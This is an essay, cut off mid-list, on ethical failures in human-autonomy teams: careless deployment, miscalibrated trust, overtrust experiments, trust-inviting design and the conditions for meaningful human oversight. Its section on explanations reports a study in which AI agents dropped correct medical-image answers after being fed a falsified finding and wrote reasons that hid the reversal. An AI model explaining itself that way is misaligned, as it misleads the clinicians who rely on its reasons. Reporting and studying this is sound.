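# Ethical failures in human-autonomy teams: trust, oversight, skill and responsibility

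## Human-autonomy teams and careless deployment

A human-autonomy team is a group of people and at least one machine that can choose some of its own actions, who depend on each other to complete a shared task. A pilot who flies beside an uncrewed aircraft that picks its own manoeuvres belongs to such a team, and so does a factory worker who passes parts back and forth with a robot. Armies, hospitals and software firms are interested in these teams because a person and a machine together may do better than either alone, especially on jobs where nobody can anticipate everything that might happen. Whether they do better depends a good deal on arrangements outside the machine: how many people watch it, what they know of its limits, how much time they have to respond when it needs help, and who answers for the result. When those arrangements are poor, people can be physically harmed, lose skills,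 or take the blame for events they could barely influence.

Some researchers define a human-autonomy team more strictly than others. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) require five elements in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University. The machine must have agency, meaning the capability and authority to act. It must communicate with the person, and its communication must make clear its intent, meaning what it is about to do and toward which goal. Person and machine must share a mental model, which is a common picture of the task, who does which part, and what each is good and bad at. Each must also depend on the other's work.

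The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* defines a team more loosely, as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. A committee of the US scientific advisory body wrote the chapter with military operations in mind. It adds that a machine member must be capable of interdependence and of some autonomy in doing its part. A soldier's gun, helmet or map is therefore not a team member, however much the soldier relies on it.

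The looser definition works better for explaining harm. A person and a machine without a shared mental model do not meet the stricter definition, but they still depend on each other, and the lack of a shared model may be why someone gets hurt.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation carries out a fixed function, whereas an autonomous machine can choose its own actions in conditions that nobody fully specified in advance. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the difference with two machines that a pilot might trust with his life. An autopilot makes sophisticated stability decisions, but the pilot sets the heading and altitude, much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and can easily check the result. If a drone replaces his human wingman on a dangerous mission, he has to give up control and believe that the drone will support him whatever happens. Lyons and colleagues expect him to accept the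 autopilot without hesitation but balk at the drone.

The boundary is less clear than this pair suggests. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are deterministic, so the distinction depends partly on the observer. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a higher level of automation. The National Academies committee counts space hardware that enters "safe mode" when it detects certain faults as highly autonomous, since nobody has to give the order. On the definition above, that is automation, because engineers fixed both the trigger and the response beforehand. The difference matters for blame because engineers can test a fixed function against the conditions they specified for it, whereas a machine with latitude will meet some conditions for the first time in use, with people around it.

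Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, argue that autonomy is a feature of a relationship, in that people grant it to a machine, ideally after testing and experience have shown that it can cope. If they are right, somebody is responsible for granting each autonomous machine its autonomy, and others can ask that person why they did so.

### Operator, designer and deployer

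Suppose a hospital buys a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The robot plans its own route, waits for lifts and steers round trolleys and people. When it cannot find a way forward, it stops and calls a supervisor in an office across town, who uses its camera to drive it clear. The nurses depend on the robot for medicines, the robot depends on the supervisor when it is stuck, and the supervisor depends on the robot to call at the right moment.

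The supervisor and the nurse who unloads the robot are both operators, people who work with or supervise the machine while it runs. The designer is the firm that builds the robot and its interface, and it decides how early the robot calls for help and what the supervisor sees on the screen. The deployer is the organisation that puts the machine to use and sets staffing, training, workload and rules. Here that is the hospital, which decides how many robots one supervisor covers and whether a porter stands by. One organisation can be both designer and deployer, as when a technology company builds a software agent and deploys it among its own staff.

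When a machine calls for help, the designer, deployer and supervisor have unequal control over what happens. Greenberg and Marble argue that a machine should not hand a task to a person who has too little time, too little information or no attention to spare, because that sets the person up to fail. They also point out that autonomy is meant to free the person for other work, yet the usual practice of handing the task back whenever the machine reaches its limits only works if the person has been following all along. In the hospital, the designer controls the timing of the call and the information that comes with it, and the deployer controls whether the supervisor is free to take it, which leaves the supervisor in control of only the seconds that remain.

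### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Many researchers call such machines teammates, while others think the word is harmful. The National Academies committee defends the word because it captures mutual dependence. A person and a machine can hold different roles in a task too complex for either alone, back each other up and adapt when demands change. Researchers have studied how human teams can do this well. The committee also expects the need for coordination to grow as machines become more capable. It grants that current AI systems fall well short of the standard for an effective teammate, but sees value in spelling out that standard so that engineers can build toward it.

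Shneiderman, a professor emeritus at the University of Maryland, makes the opposing case in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*. He prefers "supertool" or "tele-bot" (a device that a person controls from a distance) to "teammate". He complains that engineers who picture a teammate copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. He describes a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages about what was in front of its camera, when a photograph would have given them more detail, faster. He also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They argue that the label encourages people to treat a robot as they would a human colleague, and that people react negatively when it cannot fill that role. Shneiderman also cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people may misuse human-like robots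 out of emotional attachment and may wrongly expect them to bear responsibility.

The last complaint is that the word hides who is in charge. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, summarizes Shneiderman's position that talk of teammates implies shared agency and makes it unclear who is responsible, while talk of tools keeps the person's control in view. Shneiderman finds it instructive that the US Air Force stopped calling its drones "unmanned autonomous vehicles" and adopted "remotely piloted vehicles", a term that makes clear that a pilot is responsible.

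The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The National Academies committee rejects the idea that members of a team must be equal in agency, responsibility or authority, and reports general agreement in the literature that the human should be in charge. It also answers the worry about imitation well, noting that armed forces have long worked with animals and that a dog or a drone can play an important part in a disaster response without searching the way a person would. The worry about expectations is harder to answer, because the nurse who meets the robot in a corridor won't have read the committee's statement that "team" implies no equality. The remaining dispute is mostly empirical and concerns what people do differently once someone tells them that a machine is their teammate.

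*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 people that tested whether a sense of shared identity, or of depending on each other, makes people form a team relationship with a computer. Shneiderman accepts Nass's general finding that people respond socially to human-like computers, and denies only that this makes human-like design a good idea. Greenberg and Marble describe a later experiment by Walliser and colleagues, in which participants either directed a partner as a tool or worked with it as a teammate. Those in the teammate condition sent significantly more messages about the task, and sent them as readily to an autonomous agent as to a person. However, participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to human partners. So the teammate framing increased cooperation, but people still cooperated with machines on different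 terms than with each other, as both camps predicted.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of a software agent that Google developers had placed in the chats and documents of over 20 teams at a large technology company. The developers instructed the agent to adopt a friendly persona so that people would engage with it as a teammate, and it could file bugs or schedule meetings unprompted. The researchers interviewed 17 users and found that the agent missed the unwritten rules of how teams worked, and that people disagreed about what it was and how to behave toward it. Users thought it should earn its freedom to act gradually, but the developers had given it wide freedom from the start. This is one company's study of its own agent in office work, though the interviewers had no part in building the agent.

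These results do not automatically apply to other teams. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how team members depended on each other, who led and how they communicated. They found that the term "human-AI team" covered five distinct kinds of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to admit to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli question what it means to share a goal with an AI, and doubt that findings transfer from one kind of team to another. Some designers want a different metaphor, and *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick".

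"Team" is a fair word for people and machines that depend on each other, as long as it doesn't imply equal standing. Calling a product sold to a hospital or an army a "teammate" does imply equal standing, whether or not the seller intends it.

### What a machine lacks

Greenberg and Marble see personhood, and the ability to recognise it in others, as the main difference between people and machines. They also argue that a machine cannot feel vulnerable, which limits how fully it can take part in trust and teamwork. A human wingman may die from a mistake, but a machine has nothing to lose or gain, and punishment does not deter it. People therefore have little reason to be confident that a machine will understand what matters to them in situations its makers did not foresee. Greenberg and Marble add that an imbalance of vulnerability is generally enough to undermine trust even between people.

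A machine's lack of stakes can be an advantage. People with something at risk may hide errors or leave the effort to others, and Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may report uncomfortable information more freely to a machine because it will not judge them. No one expects an autopilot to care, but stakes matter more as a machine's latitude grows, because the other team members then rely on its choices in situations where no one has checked those choices.

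A machine also cannot answer for what it does, which would mean giving reasons for its conduct, accepting blame or sanction where due, and making amends. Investigators can use a robot's sensor log to find the cause of a failure, but not to determine who owes what to the patient. A robot can also produce an apology, but Greenberg and Marble note that machines generally cannot state what they are sorry for and may be unable to avoid repeating the fault. Shneiderman says that computers are never liable or accountable in any legal system, and he expects that to last. Giving machines more agency would not by itself make them accountable. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents wanted autonomous weapons to be able to refuse orders that break the rules of engagement. Such a weapon would have more agency than most, but its commanders would still have to answer for its refusals.

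A search dog has something at stake because it can be hurt, but it cannot be held accountable for missing a victim. Its handler clearly can. An autonomous machine often has no such obvious handler, so people must decide beforehand who will be accountable for its failures.

### Careless deployment

Careless deployment means putting a machine to use without reasonable precautions against failures of the team that could have been foreseen. Three conditions must hold together:

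1. The failure was foreseeable. A competent designer or deployer who looked would have seen that this kind of thing could happen, even if not the exact chain of events.
2. A reasonable precaution was available, at a cost in proportion to the harm it would have prevented.
3. Nobody with the power to take that precaution took it.

Suppose one supervisor in the hospital covers twenty robots. During the trial week, the corridors fill at the change of shift, four robots call at once, and one of them waits nine minutes. The hospital keeps the same ratio. Some months later, a robot carrying an urgent medicine waits by a lift while the supervisor deals with three others, and the patient gets the dose too late. The problem had already appeared in the trial, and the hospital could have dealt with it by adding a second supervisor for the half hour around the change of shift or by having porters carry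 urgent medicines. It did neither. The robot did what its designer intended throughout, so this is a failure of the team, and an inspection of the robot alone would miss it.

Suppose the hospital does add the second supervisor and send urgent medicines by porter, and the porter then breaks an ankle on the stairs. The harm is just as great, but it is bad luck because the third condition is not met.

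Malice can satisfy all three conditions, so it needs separate treatment. A technician who alters the robot's map to deprive a ward of its medicines foresees the harm and could prevent it, but he wants it, whereas a careless person fails to guard against a harm that nobody wanted. Both can contribute to the same event. The hospital would also have been careless if it had dismissed the technician a month earlier and left his password working.

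The hardest case to distinguish from carelessness is a risk that someone knowingly accepts for a good reason. In an epidemic, the hospital sends robots into an infectious ward after giving their supervisors two days of training instead of two weeks, because every delivery by robot keeps a porter away from infection. It tells the ward staff, stores urgent medicines on the ward and finishes the training as soon as it can. Full training was available, but waiting for it would have done more harm than good, so the second condition fails. Knowing about a risk does not by itself excuse anyone. A manager who saw the nine-minute wait and ignored it is more to blame than one who never looked. The reason must outweigh the danger, and the deployer should record it at the time, since almost anyone can find a reason after an accident. Hindsight distorts the first condition in the opposite direction, by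 making every accident look predictable.

Precautions often take little effort. The developers of the office agent that Qadri and colleagues studied asked each team member for consent, let an administrator choose the files it could reach, and gave everyone a tag that stopped it from reading a message. The National Academies committee judges that a human-AI team will not outperform people or machines alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. If a deployer neglects all of these conditions, the resulting failures are foreseeable.

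Each of the four kinds of failure discussed below, in trust, oversight, skill and responsibility, tends to lead to the next. In the hospital, months of smooth deliveries teach the supervisor that the robots seldom need watching, and the supervisor's trust is no longer calibrated, or matched to how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. The supervisor checks the screens less. The hospital's records still list a person in charge, but meaningful human control, in which the machine responds to human reasons and someone understands what it does, has been lost. The supervisor also steers the robots less often, gets worse at moving one out of a crowded corridor, and so becomes more willing to leave a robot alone even when it is wrong. When a robot finally hands over a situation it cannot manage, the supervisor is out of practice and has seconds to act. The inquiry then finds either a responsibility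 gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame though no person meets the conditions for it, or a convenient culprit at the controls. If it blames the supervisor, the hospital replaces one employee but leaves the twenty robots and the short training unchanged, and the same process begins with the next supervisor.

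## When people trust a machine too much or too little

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, warn against confusing trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A machine's trustworthiness is how well it can actually do the job. Whether a person relies on the machine depends not only on trust but also on their workload, their confidence in their own ability, and whether engaging the machine is worth the effort. For example, a supervisor who distrusts a delivery robot may still leave it to find its own way because three other robots need help.

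If something goes wrong when operators have been accepting every recommendation, the deployer cannot tell from the acceptance rate whether they believed the machine or had no time to check it. Training on the machine's limits may correct a mistaken belief, but operators who have no time to check need more staff to share the work.

Lee and See describe two kinds of poorly calibrated trust. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They add two properties that matter even when trust is about right overall. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a hospital supervisor with specific trust might trust a robot to plan a route but not to squeeze past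 a bed, and might trust it less at the change of shift than at three in the morning.

People base their trust in a machine on what it has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. The supervisor learns only about performance from months of smooth deliveries. A supervisor who also knows that the designer never tested the robot among moving beds has reason to doubt it there before it fails. According to Lee and See, trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile.

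Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) supplied the field's usual terms for the resulting behaviour. Operators "use" automation when they choose to switch it on or off, "misuse" it when they rely on it too much, and "disuse" it when they neglect or reject it. Designers and managers "abuse" automation when they automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with it. Lee and See's examples of failed reliance include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, and paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See apply "misuse" to people who unintentionally violate a system's assumptions, so the term need not imply blame. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. For example, if a manager installs an alarm that sounds all day,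 operators will soon ignore it.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They draw on Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On her account, trust is reliance on another's good will, and it leaves a person open to betrayal. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will toward them.

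Machines have no good will, so people can rely on them but cannot trust them, and a pilot who feels betrayed by an autopilot has misunderstood what it is. This argument is appealing in practice because it directs complaints to people who can answer them. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, reach a similar position from an engineering perspective. They suspect that designing a safe, trusted and ethical AI is practically impossible, but consider it feasible to design for safe, trusted and ethical use. They also argue that attributing human qualities such as ethical behaviour to AI creates unrealistic expectations.

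Critics of this view reply that people treat machines as trusted whether or not they should, and that this matters morally. Hobbs and Li describe owners of Roomba robot vacuums who named them, thought of them much as pets, and came to tolerate odd behaviour from them more than from other cleaning robots. A vacuum cleaner can do little damage, but a user who feels looked after by a machine may stop checking it, unlike one who relies on a measured failure rate and so still expects failures. A designer who encourages that feeling makes the user more vulnerable and owes the user something in return.

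The two positions are compatible. Lee and See's definition does not mention good will, so engineers who measure trust in a machine are measuring something real, though not what Baier meant. Her distinction still helps to identify who can wrong whom. If a hospital tells a nurse she can stop checking a delivery robot's drawers and she does, the hospital can betray her but the robot cannot.

### The right amount of trust in the wrong places

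Suppose that a decision aid gives the right answer in 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. The person using it is right in 80% of both, and 90% of cases are ordinary. The person could use the aid in four ways:

| Policy | Advice accepted | Right answers | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100% | 91.5% | 85 |
| Never accept | 0% | 80% | 200 |
| Accept only in ordinary cases | 90% | 93.5% | 65 |
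| Override a random tenth of cases | 90% | 90.35% | about 97 |

If a machine is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual, a person who always accepts its answer will be right 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%). A person whose own judgment is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case can raise this to 93.5% by overriding the machine only in the unusual cases (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%). If they instead override it in a random tenth of all cases, they will be right 90.35% of the time (0.9 × 91.5% + 0.1 × 80%).

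The selective user and the random user accept the same share of the advice, so a deployer cannot tell them apart by counting overrides. Yet the random user makes about 50% more errors, and even does worse than someone who accepts everything.

Overriding the aid raises accuracy by 20 percentage points in unusual cases (from 60% to 80%) and lowers it by 15 in ordinary ones (from 95% to 80%). Overriding therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 15/35, or about 43%, of the overridden cases are unusual. If the person overrides a random tenth of cases, only 10% of those are unusual. The person has to recognise unusual cases far better than chance, though not perfectly. For example, if a warning light comes on in 70% of unusual cases and 5% of ordinary ones, and the person overrides the aid whenever it is lit, accuracy rises to about 92.2%. If the light comes on in 15% of ordinary cases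 instead, accuracy falls to about 90.9%, which is worse than always accepting the aid's answer.

So a deployer who only tells operators to be more sceptical may do harm, because they will override the aid more often without learning which cases call for it. In Lee and See's terms, the random user lacks specificity. But the example counts all errors equally. If mistakes in unusual cases are the ones that kill people, it would be worth overriding the aid more often than these figures suggest.

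### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known demonstration of overtrust used a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, lead each of 26 volunteers to a conference room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech's account of the work, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the robot entering the wrong room and travelling in a circle twice. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through, and all 26 volunteers followed it.

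The researchers expected people to abandon a robot that had just failed. They suggest that it became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. However, the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, so going the other way was not foolish. Small follow-up trials provide better evidence of overtrust. Some volunteers followed the robot even when it directed them toward a dark room blocked by furniture, though others began to question it once it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

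Whether people follow a robot seems to depend a great deal on the setting. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later trial with 112 people and an unannounced smoke alarm, in which about 95% followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. But *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in Robinette's earlier studies in virtual environments, and suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase overtrust. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another group's simulated evacuation, in which a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

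Wrong advice from a machine may mislead professionals as well as novices such as evacuees. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises the results. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures don't include readings made without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the help that right advice gave.

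*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested experts both alone and with AI. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images. For half of each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one.

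The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it didn't improve every decision that depended on them. One kind of DNA test needs a tissue sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. By this measure, the AI was associated with slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side along with a wrong prediction. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side along with a correct prediction.

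The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the fall in the mammography study. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the threshold without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided. The countdown did not make harmful reversals more frequent (19 with it and 19 without), but their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

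The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes people miss a machine's errors. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They presented the figures as an AI's work but had prepared them by hand. They varied three things at random: whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether workers had to enter the correct value for any figure they rejected, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. They scored workers on the remaining seven figures, four of which were wrong.

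People who had to type in a correction let more errors through, as one would expect of people saving effort, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was therefore no lower (68% against 66%, with no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other factors). Neither the bonus nor the opening three figures had a measurable effect. Among the 1,230 people who had answered an earlier survey, those sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

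I am wary of concluding that deployers should hire sceptics, because most of the scored figures were wrong, so scepticism was bound to help. With an aid that is right 91.5% of the time, the same attitude could easily reduce accuracy. A more useful result is that participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, so willingness to check does little for people who cannot judge the answer.

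### Distrust and false alarms

The experiments above deal more with misuse than disuse, but pilots have long complained of warnings that sound for no reason. Hobbs and Li report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, but that a mistake quickly erodes this trust. They also report that frequent false alarms can lead people to switch a system off. In a study they cite of an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, one pilot said a single mistake would probably cause pilots to turn it off.

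The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and the system acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. They gave up some margin of safety in each emergency so that pilots would leave the system switched on. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since the US Air Force introduced it in 2014.

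False alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 is in danger, and that a warning system detects 99% of dangers but also gives a false warning on 1% of safe flights. Over a million flights it will give 99 true warnings and 9,999 false ones, so only about one warning in a hundred is real. A pilot who believes that any given warning is probably false has calibrated trust, but may die by ignoring a real one. Appropriate reliance therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as well as on how often the machine is right.

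People also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to alarms. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants subject to concern about how they looked to others followed AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the advice was 85% accurate, but replaced it with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that people penalise machine experts more heavily than human experts for the same error rate.

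These findings are hard to reconcile with the evacuation experiment, where a robot's poor performance minutes earlier made no difference, and the annotation experiment, where three errors at the start also had no effect. One possible explanation is that every false alarm interrupts a pilot, who learns from hundreds of them, whereas the evacuees had seen only one failure before they encountered smoke. Nobody has shown that a few visible errors reliably teach people when to doubt a machine.

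### From the laboratory to working teams

The experiments show that competent people can make mistakes with a machine's help that they would not have made alone, but not how often this happens at work. The researchers planted wrong advice in 30% of the mammograms and in over half of the scored emissions figures, and a hospital would probably not keep a system that was wrong so often. Participants may have checked the advice less than they would at work because nothing was at stake, or more because they knew they were being studied. Most also used the system only briefly, so the studies provide little evidence about complacency after months of monitoring.

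Wagner, one of the researchers behind the evacuation experiment, argues against assuming that laboratory results carry over to emergencies. People in danger are tense and inattentive, and may react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. He wants experiments with real robots under conditions close to a real emergency. Holbrook (2023) explains that such experiments are rare because a sham emergency has to be convincing, acceptable to an ethics board, and safe for people who believe it is real.

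A population-scale study by Fenton and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, suggests that an aid can make a working medical service worse. The study examined software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It measured accuracy as the chance that a reading ranks a woman with cancer above a woman without it. Accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without. The software is now old, and clinics that adopted it may have differed from others in ways that affected the result.

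The harm may also fall on the most skilled readers, whom a deployer would not think to watch. In another study that Roy and colleagues cite, similar software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. This is compatible with the finding that experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than novices, because skilled readers may still have more to lose from the bad advice they accept. A hospital that looked only at its average could miss this harm.

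### Explanations, displayed confidence and deciding first

Designers often propose to improve calibration by having the machine explain its advice. An explanation can help if it shows the operator that the machine has overlooked something, but it can also just make the advice more persuasive. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) placed people in a simulated evacuation in which a robot directed them one way while a crowd went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, even when the messages were uninformative. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists an interface that displayed example images and marked the cells the AI had detected, but the harmful reversals still occurred.

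An explanation may also misrepresent how the machine reached its answer. Roy and colleagues asked AI agents yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding attributed to a radiologist. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. Across the models, the written reasons for such reversals almost never mentioned a conflict and usually cited the image. A doctor who read them would have seen a confident interpretation of the image and no sign that the agent had changed its answer. The pilot used only 20 images and models from one company, but it gives a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as a check on the answer.

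Displaying the machine's confidence comes closer to meeting the need in the worked example, because it could show the operator which cases are unusual. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score for each prediction helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve their decisions. Given the arithmetic above, this is probably because low confidence is useful only if the person can do better than the machine in those cases, which takes knowledge the machine lacks. The score must also be accurate in conditions for which the designer has little data, because that is where the operator most needs it.

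A deployer can instead ask people to decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, such as having them wait for the advice. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a firm that judges its product by user satisfaction is likely to remove them. Deciding first also gives people an answer to defend. The participants who discarded 85%-accurate advice for their own poor guesses had already committed to an answer.

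Of the three measures, deciding first has the best evidence against misuse. I would use it mostly where the person is good at the task and wrong advice would do more harm. Where the person does little better than guessing, it mainly risks disuse. I would trust explanations least, unless the designer has tested them on cases where the machine is wrong, because an explanation that makes people accept advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, will look like a success whenever the machine is right. Whichever measure is used, operators still need to be told plainly where the machine fails, which the selective user in the worked example knew.

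### When inviting trust is deception

Designers can raise trust in a machine without making it any better, by adding features that don't indicate how often it is right. Holbrook cites studies that found greater trust in human-like robots. Hobbs and Li cite research in which a picture of a human expert in the interface affected people's trust, though older adults were less affected than others. Lee and See note that people more readily accept software whose manner matches their own personality, so a dominant user may prefer "You should definitely do this" to "Perhaps you should do this".

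Names can have the same effect. Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot if a sign on it said it was a child-care robot. Such a name describes the machine's purpose, which Lee and See count among the bases of trust, and users usually can't test whether that description is accurate. Tesla's "Autopilot" is a familiar example, and the verdict against the company comes up later in connection with blame.

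Inviting trust can be acceptable, as it is with a surgeon's uniform or a well-made handrail. A designer or seller deceives people by using a name or a human-like feature to make them believe that a machine is more capable, or more concerned for them, than it is. A firm that never found out what its customers believed is careless rather than deceptive. But if its own trials show that customers overestimate the machine, and it keeps the name because the name sells, its claim that it did not intend to mislead them becomes very weak.

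Dangerous beliefs about robots are usually about what they can do. Sellers may object that nobody mistakes a robot for a person, which is mostly true, but the evacuees could believe that the robot could lead them out without thinking it was human. Sellers may also point to a warning in the manual, but a visitor in a burning building is unlikely to have read it. A warning helps only if it reaches the person at risk and is strong enough to counter what the machine's name suggests.

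A useful test of a feature is whether it would still work if users knew all the facts about the machine. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has eyes that turn toward the corridor it is about to enter. They still help a nurse who knows they are painted plastic, because they show her where the robot will go. But if the robot's warm voice makes her stop checking the medicines, that effect depends on her not knowing how often the robot delivers the wrong ones. The hospital could keep the voice if it also told her the error rate and she went on checking.

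Ayanna Howard, one of the researchers behind the evacuation experiment, wants designers of robots that evoke trust to build in ways of reducing that trust when it would hurt the person. She thinks a firm whose robot has just led someone into the wrong room should make the robot tell people to follow the exit signs instead, even if the sign on the robot's side is technically accurate.

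## What human oversight requires

Organisations that worry about misplaced trust in a machine often assign a person to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can be present, and able to influence part of a process, without controlling it. One of their examples is an operator whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

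An overseer who is going to prevent harm needs five things:

- information about the situation and about what the machine is doing, in a form they can use
- time to understand the problem and act before the harm occurs
- competence to recognise a wrong decision and make a better one
- authority to stop or overrule the machine, which includes both permission and a working control
- sustained attention, so that they are looking when the failure comes

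Meeting one of these conditions fully does not make up for failing to meet another. A reviewer with full authority but no time will approve whatever appears. Improving one condition can also worsen another, since a more informative display takes longer to read and a longer shift wears down attention. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the school, discusses the people who review automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They have many cases and a tight schedule, and people may not be good at judging such cases anyway. These reviewers may therefore lack both time and competence.

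### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people oversee good machines poorly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something abnormal happens.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The designer makes errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also cannot automate a task without knowing how, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection with no planned support. Broadly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

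Taking over from automation requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and Bainbridge concludes that an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. Taking over also requires a sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get this feel. An operator who must act at once has to decide with minimal information. Something has probably also gone wrong with the plant when an operator has to take over, so they need more skill than usual despite having lost some through lack of practice.

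Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers may require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and by more exact criteria. Nobody can follow its decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor check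 on the result.

This last step does not hold for every machine, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and the operator may have information that the machine lacks. For example, a driver does not need to follow a car's calculations to see that it is heading toward a person.

Bainbridge did not conclude that operators were useless. She recommended different arrangements for different speeds of failure:

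- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down.
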